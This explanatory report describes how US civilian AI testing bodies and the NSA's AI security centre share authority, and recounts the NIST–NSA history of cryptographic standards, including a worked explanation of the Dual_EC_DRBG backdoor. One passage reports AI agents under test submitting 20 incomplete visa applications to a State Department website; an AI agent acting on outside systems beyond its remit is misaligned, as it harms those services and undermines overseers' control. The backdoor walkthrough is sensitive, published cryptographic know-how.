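# How National AI Safety Institutes and Intelligence-Agency Security Centres Divide the Work

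## The institutions and how authority is divided between them

Governments that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide the work between two kinds of body. A civilian institute measures what commercial models can do and helps industry write voluntary standards. A security centre inside an intelligence agency works with secret information about foreign threats and protects the systems that the armed forces and spy agencies depend on. In the United States, the civilian body is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The security centre is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

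Some models concern both safety institutes and security centres. In the spring of 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released its model Mythos only to a group of American companies, because the model was so good at finding critical flaws in software. According to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), that decision probably helped push the Trump administration away from its hands-off policy towards developers.

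If another company now finished a similar model, no single American agency would have the authority to test it, decide who sees the results, and get the weaknesses repaired. The results would be sensitive because a good test may produce a list of unrepaired weaknesses in software that banks and ministries use. The civilian institute can test the model if the company agrees. The NSA can compare the results with what it knows about foreign hackers, and its director can order emergency measures on classified and military networks. A third agency gives such orders for the ordinary networks of civilian departments. Much of the flawed software runs on private machines, where federal agencies mostly give advice.

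### The two American centres

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST in 2023, and in August 2024 the institute signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. An associated consortium of outside organisations grew from about 200 members to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing.

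On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center (AISC) became the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. CAISI's duties barely changed. In the 2025 announcement, as reproduced by the policy organisation SSTI, its first task was to work with other parts of NIST on guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISSI's first task is the same, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of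 a particular laboratory.

The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, which companies can decline. A developer lets government evaluators examine a model, often before release, and gets their findings in return. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps evaluators measure what a model can do, since a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. A tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work but little about the model's ability.

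Other parts of the work need no access to secrets or to a company's unreleased products. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. It also works with a NIST laboratory and the National Science Foundation to promote industry-led standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. NIST says this effort includes research on the security and identity of agents.

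General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, after an internal study found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems. He put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for joint work with industry, because AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility", as Breaking Defense quoted him. The new centre was to bring together the NSA's scattered work on AI security and draw on foreign intelligence. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that it would also become the focal point for "best practices, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks" across the national security agencies and the defence industry, and much of that wording would suit a standards institute equally well.

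Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still uses that definition. Roughly, a system learns the wrong thing when somebody tampers with its training data, does the wrong thing when an attacker manipulates it, and reveals the wrong thing when it leaks secrets. This definition covers what others can do to a model, while CAISSI's evaluations deal largely with what a model could do to others or help a person do. The two concerns overlap on software flaws, because a model that finds them is a danger to every system the NSA protects and also a tool for protecting it.

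The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page and on the NSA's page compare as follows.

| Task | CAISSI | SISC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with developers | Primary contact for industry on testing and research; voluntary agreements | Partnerships with industry, national laboratories and academia | Yes: both approach the same companies |
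| Security guidance | Guidelines and best practices; help with voluntary standards | Develops, evaluates and promotes best practices | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | No stated duty | None on paper |
| Weaknesses in AI systems | Leads assessments of vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems | Detects and counters vulnerabilities that affect the nation and its allies | Yes, where the system is foreign |
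| State of foreign AI | Leads assessments of adversaries' capabilities and of international competition | No stated duty, though it draws on intelligence about adversaries | Partial |
| Protection of systems in use | No stated duty | National security systems and the defence industry | None |
| International role | Opposes burdensome foreign regulation; works for American dominance of standards | No stated duty beyond protecting allies | Little |

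The verbs in such texts indicate how much authority each agency has. An agency that leads is responsible for the result, agencies that coordinate act jointly, and an agency that must be consulted only gives its view. According to its list, CAISSI leads three kinds of evaluation and coordinates on methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. SISC's page uses no such terms, so the two lists do not show which centre prevails when both assess the same foreign model. The blank beside "dangerous capabilities" does not describe the NSA as a whole, because Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the agency's director determine which models count as "covered frontier models", the government's term for those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

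### Civilian systems and national security systems

SISC's mission covers the defence industry and "national security systems", a legal category for government information systems that serve intelligence, military or classified work. Separate rules govern the security of these systems, a separation that the Computer Security Act of 1987 helped to fix in law. For the ordinary systems of civilian departments, NIST writes the standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs most of the daily defence and can issue binding directives. The June 2026 order follows the same division. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists national security systems, War Department systems and civilian federal systems as separate areas of cyber defence.

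Whether a system counts as a national security system depends on how it is used, regardless of who owns it. A civilian department that stores classified files therefore owns national security systems too, and may run them in the same building as its ordinary ones. The boundary is uncertain enough that the current presidential policy sets up a working group to determine which civilian agencies' systems qualify.

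That policy is National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), which Trump signed on 12 June 2026. It replaced National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42) of July 1990, which had made the NSA Director the "National Manager" for the security of these systems, and a memorandum of January 2022 that had strengthened the role. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), keeps the National Manager. The director sets minimum requirements for cryptography, assesses the state of security across the government and runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies systems. He may also examine an agency's system for openings to foreign interception if he first tells the agency's chief information officer. When a known or reasonably suspected threat is substantial enough, he may issue an emergency directive to the head of any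 agency that operates such a system.

The Committee on National Security Systems sets the standing rules. It has four members: the chief information officers of the War Department, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the National Manager, who acts through a deputy. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The memorandum also required the committee to decide within 90 days which of the National Manager's existing binding directives to keep, to absorb those into its own rules, and to have the National Manager rescind the originals. NSPM-12 thus seems to have moved authority over standing rules from the NSA Director, who is the National Manager, to a committee in which he is one of four members, although his agency supplies the committee's permanent staff.

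NIST's position is odd because the Secretary of Commerce, like the Director of CISA, may only recommend an adviser to the committee, yet national security systems must meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee has its own policy for commercial cryptography. If NIST turned a CAISSI guideline on securing AI models into a cybersecurity standard, it would presumably apply by default inside the NSA. The rules the NSA writes for national security systems do not bind a civilian department's ordinary network.

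Civilian and intelligence systems run some of the same software. In November 2026 the NSA lost the use of NSANet, its internal classified network, and most employees at its headquarters stayed at home for days. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) reports that officials said this was not a cyberattack. The outage seemed to result from how the agency handled updates for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of the world's websites. The most sensitive intelligence systems kept working, and a source said this was partly because some were so old and isolated. Trump administration officials called the disruption a consequence of the spread of AI, a claim that is hard to check from outside. The case shows why a flaw in common software cannot be treated as only a civilian matter, whoever finds it, and that repairs can be disruptive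 even for an agency full of specialists.

### What each side lacks

Access to information is divided by level of classification. American rules grade secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. Some Top Secret material is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information, which protects intelligence sources and methods, or through special access programmes, which admit only people approved for the particular programme. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to either. The levels also have separate networks. NSPM-12, for instance, requires the committee's staff to make its guidance available on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret compartmented systems. A model that runs in a company's commercial cloud is not available on the classified networks until someone installs it there.

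CAISSI's mandate to lead evaluations covers only unclassified work. Its staff can establish that a model finds flaws in a set of test programs, but judging whether those flaws resemble the ones a foreign service is exploiting this month requires people with access to the intelligence and a classified room to work in. CAISSI relies on others for both. Its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISSI convenes the taskforce, which dates from autumn 2024, when the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, its directive on AI. CAISSI is also short of money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

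The NSA has the secure facilities, clearances and intelligence, but it cannot easily be open about its work. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. A civilian institute can publish its methods, so that a developer or a foreign government can repeat a test and dispute the result. Civilian status does not guarantee such openness, however. AP found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and FedScoop noted that NIST had never shared records of its consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

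The NSA's double mission creates a deeper difficulty. The agency collects foreign signals intelligence and also has a cybersecurity mission, according to International Business Times' *NSA's Highly Classified Internal Network Goes Down*. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations. These jobs can conflict because an unrepaired flaw in a widely used program may be a way into both a foreign ministry's computers and an American hospital's. People who collect intelligence benefit if the flaw stays secret, while those who defend networks benefit if the maker repairs it. A company that gives the NSA a model able to find hundreds of such flaws has to trust the agency to resolve that conflict well, usually out of public view.

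There is still a serious argument for combining offence and defence, which is that people who break into systems know best how systems fail. SISC appeals to this idea when it promises to bring "a hacker mindset to defense". The agency's leaders have changed their minds about how closely to join the two sides. A 2016 reorganisation merged offensive and defensive operations, but RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) says the NSA never fully carried it out. RedState is a partisan site and was relaying another outlet's report. The same article says the present director, General Joshua Rudd, is to create separate organisations for AI and for cybersecurity, among others, by mid-January 2027. SISC has belonged to the cybersecurity side since its founding, so such a split would raise the question of where it should go.

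OpenAI and other companies wanted evaluation under a civilian agency, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The guide also records that AISC was already working with CAISI on evaluations, so the choice is partly about who leads their joint work.

### The other agencies, and four ways to divide work badly

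CISA coordinates security guidance for 16 critical infrastructure sectors as well as working for civilian departments. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office of a few dozen people, advises on cyber policy and reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order. The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and sets priorities for collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also have classified facilities and deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Horizon names them as possible sites for classified evaluation.

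For judging such a crowd the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a vocabulary.

*Fragmentation*, the loosest of its terms, means that several agencies work in one broad area of national need. AI security clearly fits that definition. Horizon's guide has eleven entries for the departments, agencies and offices involved. One is the Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier and was now to lead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

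Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, carry out similar activities or serve similar users. CAISSI looks for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, and SISC detects vulnerabilities in AI that affect the nation. These activities are much the same, but a company deciding whether to adopt a Chinese model needs a different answer from a military command protecting a classified network, and the command may need one that can't be published.

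*Duplication* is narrower and means providing the same service to the same users. It would arise if both centres ran the same cyber tests on one unreleased model and each sent the developer its findings, or if both advised a developer that is also a defence contractor on protecting its models from theft. The mandates permit this, and only cooperation between the centres prevents it. Two independent tests can still be worthwhile when an error would be serious, and GAO does not treat every case of duplication as waste.

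Finally, a *gap* is a task that no body has been assigned, or that the assigned body lacks the authority, information or staff to do. CISA illustrates the second kind. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, just as the new order gave it more to do. AI incident reporting is closer to the first kind. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. In October Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, said that a central priority was to establish how companies report such events and how government and industry respond. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that his task force had 120 days from 4 October to send the president its recommendations,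 and that mandatory reporting was among the options.

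## Cryptographic standards: NIST and the NSA since 1987

The American centres for testing AI are only a few years old, but their parent agencies, NIST and the NSA, have shared the job of setting cryptographic standards since the 1980s. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a message secret or proves who sent it. A standard fixes the exact algorithm, so that a bank's server and a browser from another company can work together. Civilian departments have to use the algorithms that NIST approves, and much of industry uses them too. NIST has always needed help choosing them. The NSA claims to be the largest American employer of mathematicians (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), and part of their work is to break other countries' codes.

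The first standard of this kind, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, gave people reasons both to welcome the NSA's help and to distrust it. IBM designed it with the NSA's involvement. The agency convinced IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and IBM kept quiet about how it had chosen the tables of numbers at the algorithm's core. Critics thought the key was too short and suspected a hidden weakness in the tables. In 1990 two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful method of attack that IBM and the NSA had known for years and kept secret. The tables resisted it unusually well. The critics were right about the key, however. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days by trying possibilities in turn.

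### Why Congress chose the civilian agency

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA Director in charge of securing government computers and communications, including those holding sensitive but unclassified information. Two years later his national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that defined "sensitive" broadly enough to include economic, financial and agricultural data. Officials had also begun visiting commercial database companies and asking about foreign customers. Members of Congress objected to giving military and intelligence officials so much control over civilian information, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987.

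The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards and guidelines for unclassified federal systems. The bureau, renamed NIST later that year, was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate but make the decisions itself. Supporters of the law feared that an agency used to secrecy would restrict information that business and the public needed. Cost was also a concern, since security designed for military use can be far too expensive for a civilian office. The act also required agencies to write a security plan for each sensitive system and send it to both bodies for comment.

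The NSA kept responsibility for military and intelligence systems. According to *Computer Security Roles of NIST and NSA*, a bulletin from the early 1990s, this did not include equipment for "routine administrative and business applications". An unclassified payroll computer at the Pentagon would therefore come under NIST's standards. NIST's computer security staff also offered departments direct help with risk management, training, encryption and viruses.

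### The 1989 memorandum

Congress had not specified how NIST would obtain the NSA's advice. In March 1989, Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, and Vice Admiral William Studeman, director of the NSA, signed a memorandum of understanding to settle the question. Kammer said the memorandum "provides a structure for discussions" when a classified or national security issue conflicts with civilian ones (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

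*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the agreement, which begins by acknowledging NIST's responsibilities under the act. The agencies agreed to review departments' security plans jointly, exchange work plans and avoid duplicating each other's efforts. NIST also agreed to request the NSA's assistance on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms.

The memorandum worked mainly through a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three from each agency. Before NIST disclosed a technique for protecting sensitive civilian information, the group had to review it for consistency with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the President. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved.

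This last condition favoured the NSA. NIST had to publish standards to do its job, while the NSA lost nothing if a standard that worried it never appeared. Because the two sides had equal numbers and nobody could break a tie, the NSA could delay a civilian standard by disagreeing. NIST's only recourse was to persuade the Commerce Secretary to challenge the Pentagon.

Congress's reviewers at GAO soon came to believe that the memorandum might give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended, because it did not adequately specify NIST's authority over the NSA's involvement in NIST's functions. In GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) acknowledged that the agreement did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, but expected it to define the agencies' future relationship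 anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, also concluded in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) that the memorandum appeared to cede much more authority to the NSA than the act had granted.

The NSA designed the algorithm for the Digital Signature Standard, which NIST proposed in 1991. A digital signature proves who wrote an electronic document and that nobody has changed it since. In a text that PRIVACY Forum preserves, the NSA explained that it had traditionally insisted on centralised trusted centres, but had "designed technical modifications" because NIST wanted a more decentralised approach. NIST could therefore ask for changes and get them, but it relied on the NSA for the design and was poorly placed to notice if that design served some other purpose.

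### Dual_EC_DRBG

That weakness became important with a random-number generator. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them from random numbers. A computer usually starts with a short secret seed and uses an algorithm called a deterministic random bit generator to stretch it into a long stream of bits. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages without breaking the encryption.

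In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the other three, and academics had already found a slight bias in its output. It relies on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third. If P is a point and s a whole number, sP means P added to itself s times.

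The standard printed two fixed points, P and Q. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A, and sᵢ for the generator's secret internal state at step i. Each step then consists of a state update and an output:

sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

rᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢ₊₁Q)

The generator releases rᵢ₊₁ without its first 16 bits. On the 256-bit curve, that leaves 240 bits of output per step.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. She can recover the state in the following way.

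1. She sees 240 bits of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the true rᵢ₊₁.
2. For each candidate she puts the value into the curve's equation as x and solves for y. Roughly half of the candidates match no point and drop out. The correct one gives her the point A = sᵢ₊₁Q, or its mirror image −A, which has the same first coordinate and works just as well.
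3. She multiplies by d. Since dA = d(sᵢ₊₁Q) = sᵢ₊₁(dQ) = sᵢ₊₁P, she now has a point that only the generator should be able to compute.
4. Its first coordinate is x(sᵢ₊₁P), which by the update rule is sᵢ₊₂, the next internal state.
5. She computes the next output from each remaining candidate and compares it with what the generator really produces. A few more bytes are enough to eliminate the wrong guesses.

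She can then predict every output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. The first step is realistic because common internet protocols send some random numbers unencrypted at the start of a connection.

Some such d exists for any two points that the standard could have printed, so the concern is whether anybody knows it. Calculating d from P and Q means solving the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also makes elliptic-curve encryption secure. With the methods publicly known in 2006, this would have taken about 2¹²⁸ steps. But a person who makes the points can pick a secret number e and publish Q = eP. The inverse of e, modulo the number of points in the group, is then d, and the published Q looks exactly like one chosen honestly.

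An honest designer could have removed the doubt by using a hash function to derive Q from a public phrase. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result towards a point with a known d. The 2006 standard gave no such derivation for its default points. An appendix explained how users could generate their own, but a product had to use the default points to get government certification.

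Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a back door. Bruce Schneier and others then advised people to avoid the generator. NIST left it in the standard for nearly eight more years.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One of them, a budget request, listed "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies" among the aims of an NSA programme. The *Times* linked this work to the 2006 generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and reported, citing an internal memo, that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the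 generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final revision in June 2015.

### What the evidence shows about intent

It is certain that the attack on the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG works mathematically and that the NSA wrote the generator. In a 2004 exchange that NIST later released, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked a consultant working on the draft where the constant Q came from. The consultant answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it verifiably. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made the generator the default in its software under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products.

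The claim that the NSA kept and used d is an inference. No public document contains the number or shows a message that the agency read with it. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning was "regrettable", but he did not admit to a back door. The inference is still strong, because it is hard to think of another good reason to promote a slow and slightly biased generator and to refuse the one step that would have shown it was safe.

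The design of Dual_EC_DRBG put American companies at risk whatever the NSA intended, because anyone who could replace the point Q with one of their own choosing could create their own back door. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a Q that Juniper had chosen. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new point decrypt customers' traffic.

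### The 2014 review

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the flawed generator had ended up in a NIST standard. The committee recruited seven experts, among them the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and published its findings in July 2014. It found that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise and had too few cryptographers of its own to question it. The committee told NIST to hire more of them and to build closer ties with academic researchers. It accepted that NIST would keep asking the NSA for advice, but said NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

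This finding implies that independence requires expertise as well as legal authority. The 1987 act had already given NIST the authority to refuse the NSA's advice, but NIST did not have enough people who could tell that they should. No one suggests that the NSA had to invoke the 60-day dispute procedure to get Dual_EC_DRBG adopted. The committee also asked NIST to review its legal obligation to consult the NSA and to recommend changes wherever this requirement interfered with good standards, but Congress has kept the obligation.

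In 2016 NIST published new rules for its cryptographic work, which committed it to releasing open drafts, taking public comment, recording how it reached decisions and acknowledging the NSA's contributions. NIST had worked openly before. It chose the Advanced Encryption Standard in an open contest between 1997 and 2000, which two Belgians won, and ran another contest between 2007 and 2012. It adopted the NSA's generator in the same decade that it ran some of the most open procedures in government.

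### The post-quantum competition

The next large contest concerned quantum computers. Most public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection, relies either on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as RSA does, or on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer would break both. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematical problems, which experts believe even a quantum computer could not solve.

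The NSA helped to start NIST's open process for producing standards for quantum-resistant algorithms. In 2005 the agency had urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, but in 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant algorithms. No carefully examined standards for these existed yet, so NIST set out to produce some, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

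NIST issued its call for algorithms in December 2016 and required each team to publish a full specification, working code and an argument for why its algorithm was secure. It received 82 submissions by the deadline a year later and accepted 69 as complete. Researchers around the world, including the competing teams, then tried to break them. NIST reduced the field to 26 in 2019 and to seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020, publishing its reasons each time. It selected four winners in July 2022 and issued standards based on three of them in August 2024: ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which make digital signatures. The three use more than one kind of mathematics, and FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reported that NIST was still evaluating other algorithms as possible backups.

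Public scrutiny exposed serious flaws in some candidates, as it was supposed to. Early in 2022 Ward Beullens broke a version of one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had survived years of review, so public review can't be relied on to find flaws by a given date. But the people who found these flaws didn't need a clearance or an invitation, and they could publish at once.

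The NSA advised NIST during the competition. NIST's staff said they made the decisions themselves, but some doubt remains about how much the advice influenced them. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had algorithms in the contest, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He says the records NIST released include a 2016 list of project members with several NSA employees on it. He also disputes NIST's estimate of the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM. Anyone can check that argument without knowing what the NSA told NIST, because the algorithm and the calculation are public.

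In September 2022 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to plan for the strongest versions of two of the winners, later named ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This offers some reassurance, though not proof, that the NSA knew of no practical weakness in them, since such a weakness would put American military secrets at risk. It also reverses NIST's old dependence on the NSA, because the NSA now protects classified systems with algorithms that a civilian agency chose in public.

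### Executive Order 14412

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, divides the work of moving to these standards among a larger group of agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, shares the lead with the National Cyber Director.

| Task | Responsible | Role of others |
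|---|---|---|
| National policy and strategy for the transition | OMB and the National Cyber Director lead | National security adviser and OMB's administrator for electronic government consulted |
| Technical guidance for agencies | NIST | NSA and CISA consulted |
| Requirements for important civilian systems | OMB | CISA and the National Cyber Director consulted |
| Annual report on national security systems | NSA Director, as National Manager | Report goes to the President through the Committee on National Security Systems |
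| Help for critical infrastructure | The agency in charge of each sector | Works with CISA |
| Guidance on listing the cryptography inside a product | CISA | NIST coordinates |
| Persuading other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms | State Department | Works with NIST, the Director of National Intelligence and others |

Civilian agencies must use post-quantum methods for setting up keys on their most important systems by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. OMB wants the remaining systems to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST must first complete a pilot of the transition on some of its own systems by December 2027. It must also speed up the programme that validates cryptographic products. A proposed procurement rule would require contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

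On paper, this is the arrangement Congress wanted in 1987. NIST is responsible for the guidance, and the NSA is consulted but has no power to delay it. There is no working group in which the two are equals. The order does not assign anyone to receive a private report from a company that an algorithm in use today is weaker than everyone thought, and it does not require an agency that receives one to share it with NIST.

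### The statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected algorithms.

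The NSA issued its own, more urgent advice on the same day for owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the agency called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", and that systems which could not be repaired at once should be isolated and monitored. The NSA also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use, some of them common on websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). A reasonable explanation for the more urgent tone is that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog, while most people's shopping records do not need such protection. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later.

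NIST did not sign the joint statement but published its own, NIST (2026), in the early evening of 3 December. It said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up the transition. It also said it urgently needed to re-evaluate its projections for older cryptography. Soghoian adds that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but did not name them, and that its home page did not link to the statement.

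NIST had apparently assessed different results from the ones that worried the other agencies. On 30 November Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method faster than earlier ones for keys much larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in NIST's standards, the method would need far more computing power than attacks that are themselves impractical, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers whose findings MeriTalk summarised. Anthropic nevertheless had less long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use, according to its announcement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). NIST did not mention the separate discoveries that companies had disclosed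 privately to the government.

Outsiders had to infer the NSA's reasons from its advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, compared the algorithms the agency now discouraged with those it still allowed, and inferred that somebody had found a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a curve approved by NIST, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean something much less serious than the word suggests. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. SMBlog interpreted the advice differently, because the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. These accounts conflict on RSA, and the government has confirmed none of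 them.

It is not publicly known whether NIST had access to the private findings. Two members of Congress had asked on 30 November for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and officials of several agencies, including NIST, so they expected it to have something to contribute. The eight technology companies that supported the government's advice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, told everyone to adopt NIST's algorithms. But most of the public information about the problem those algorithms were meant to fix came from the NSA, in guidance written for military and intelligence systems. A civilian department that wanted to know whether its current encryption was safe got more help from that guidance than from NIST, the agency responsible for advising it.

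### What outsiders can and cannot check

Publication made it possible to check one of that week's two sets of findings. Anthropic had sent its lattice papers to several cryptographers in November, and *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how alarming rumours spread before the company and the review group published. Once the papers were out, anyone with the training could compare the claim with the standards. Rumours about the other findings continued because there was nothing to compare them with.

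The American government has let a few outsiders examine secret cryptography. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that let officials recover the keys. The NSA had designed the chip's algorithm, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Five outside cryptographers examined Skipjack at the government's invitation and found no weakness, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full algorithm since it was declassified in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T experimented with the hardware and found that users could defeat the key-recovery feature, which was separate from the algorithm the cryptographers had reported on.

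AI tests are harder to open to outside review than cryptographic algorithms. A cryptographic standard fits in a document and stays the same for years, whereas a company may replace a model within months and rarely gives outsiders a copy. Evaluators often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and a good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks. Even a civilian institute therefore can't publish everything. The NSA now judges AI models with a classified benchmark whose method is also secret. Shumow and Ferguson could raise their doubts about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 because NIST had published the equations and both points. If the NSA sets a threshold badly, or its test misses a dangerous ability, nobody outside the cleared group has the information to find the mistake.

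## Evaluating commercial security products: two joint programmes

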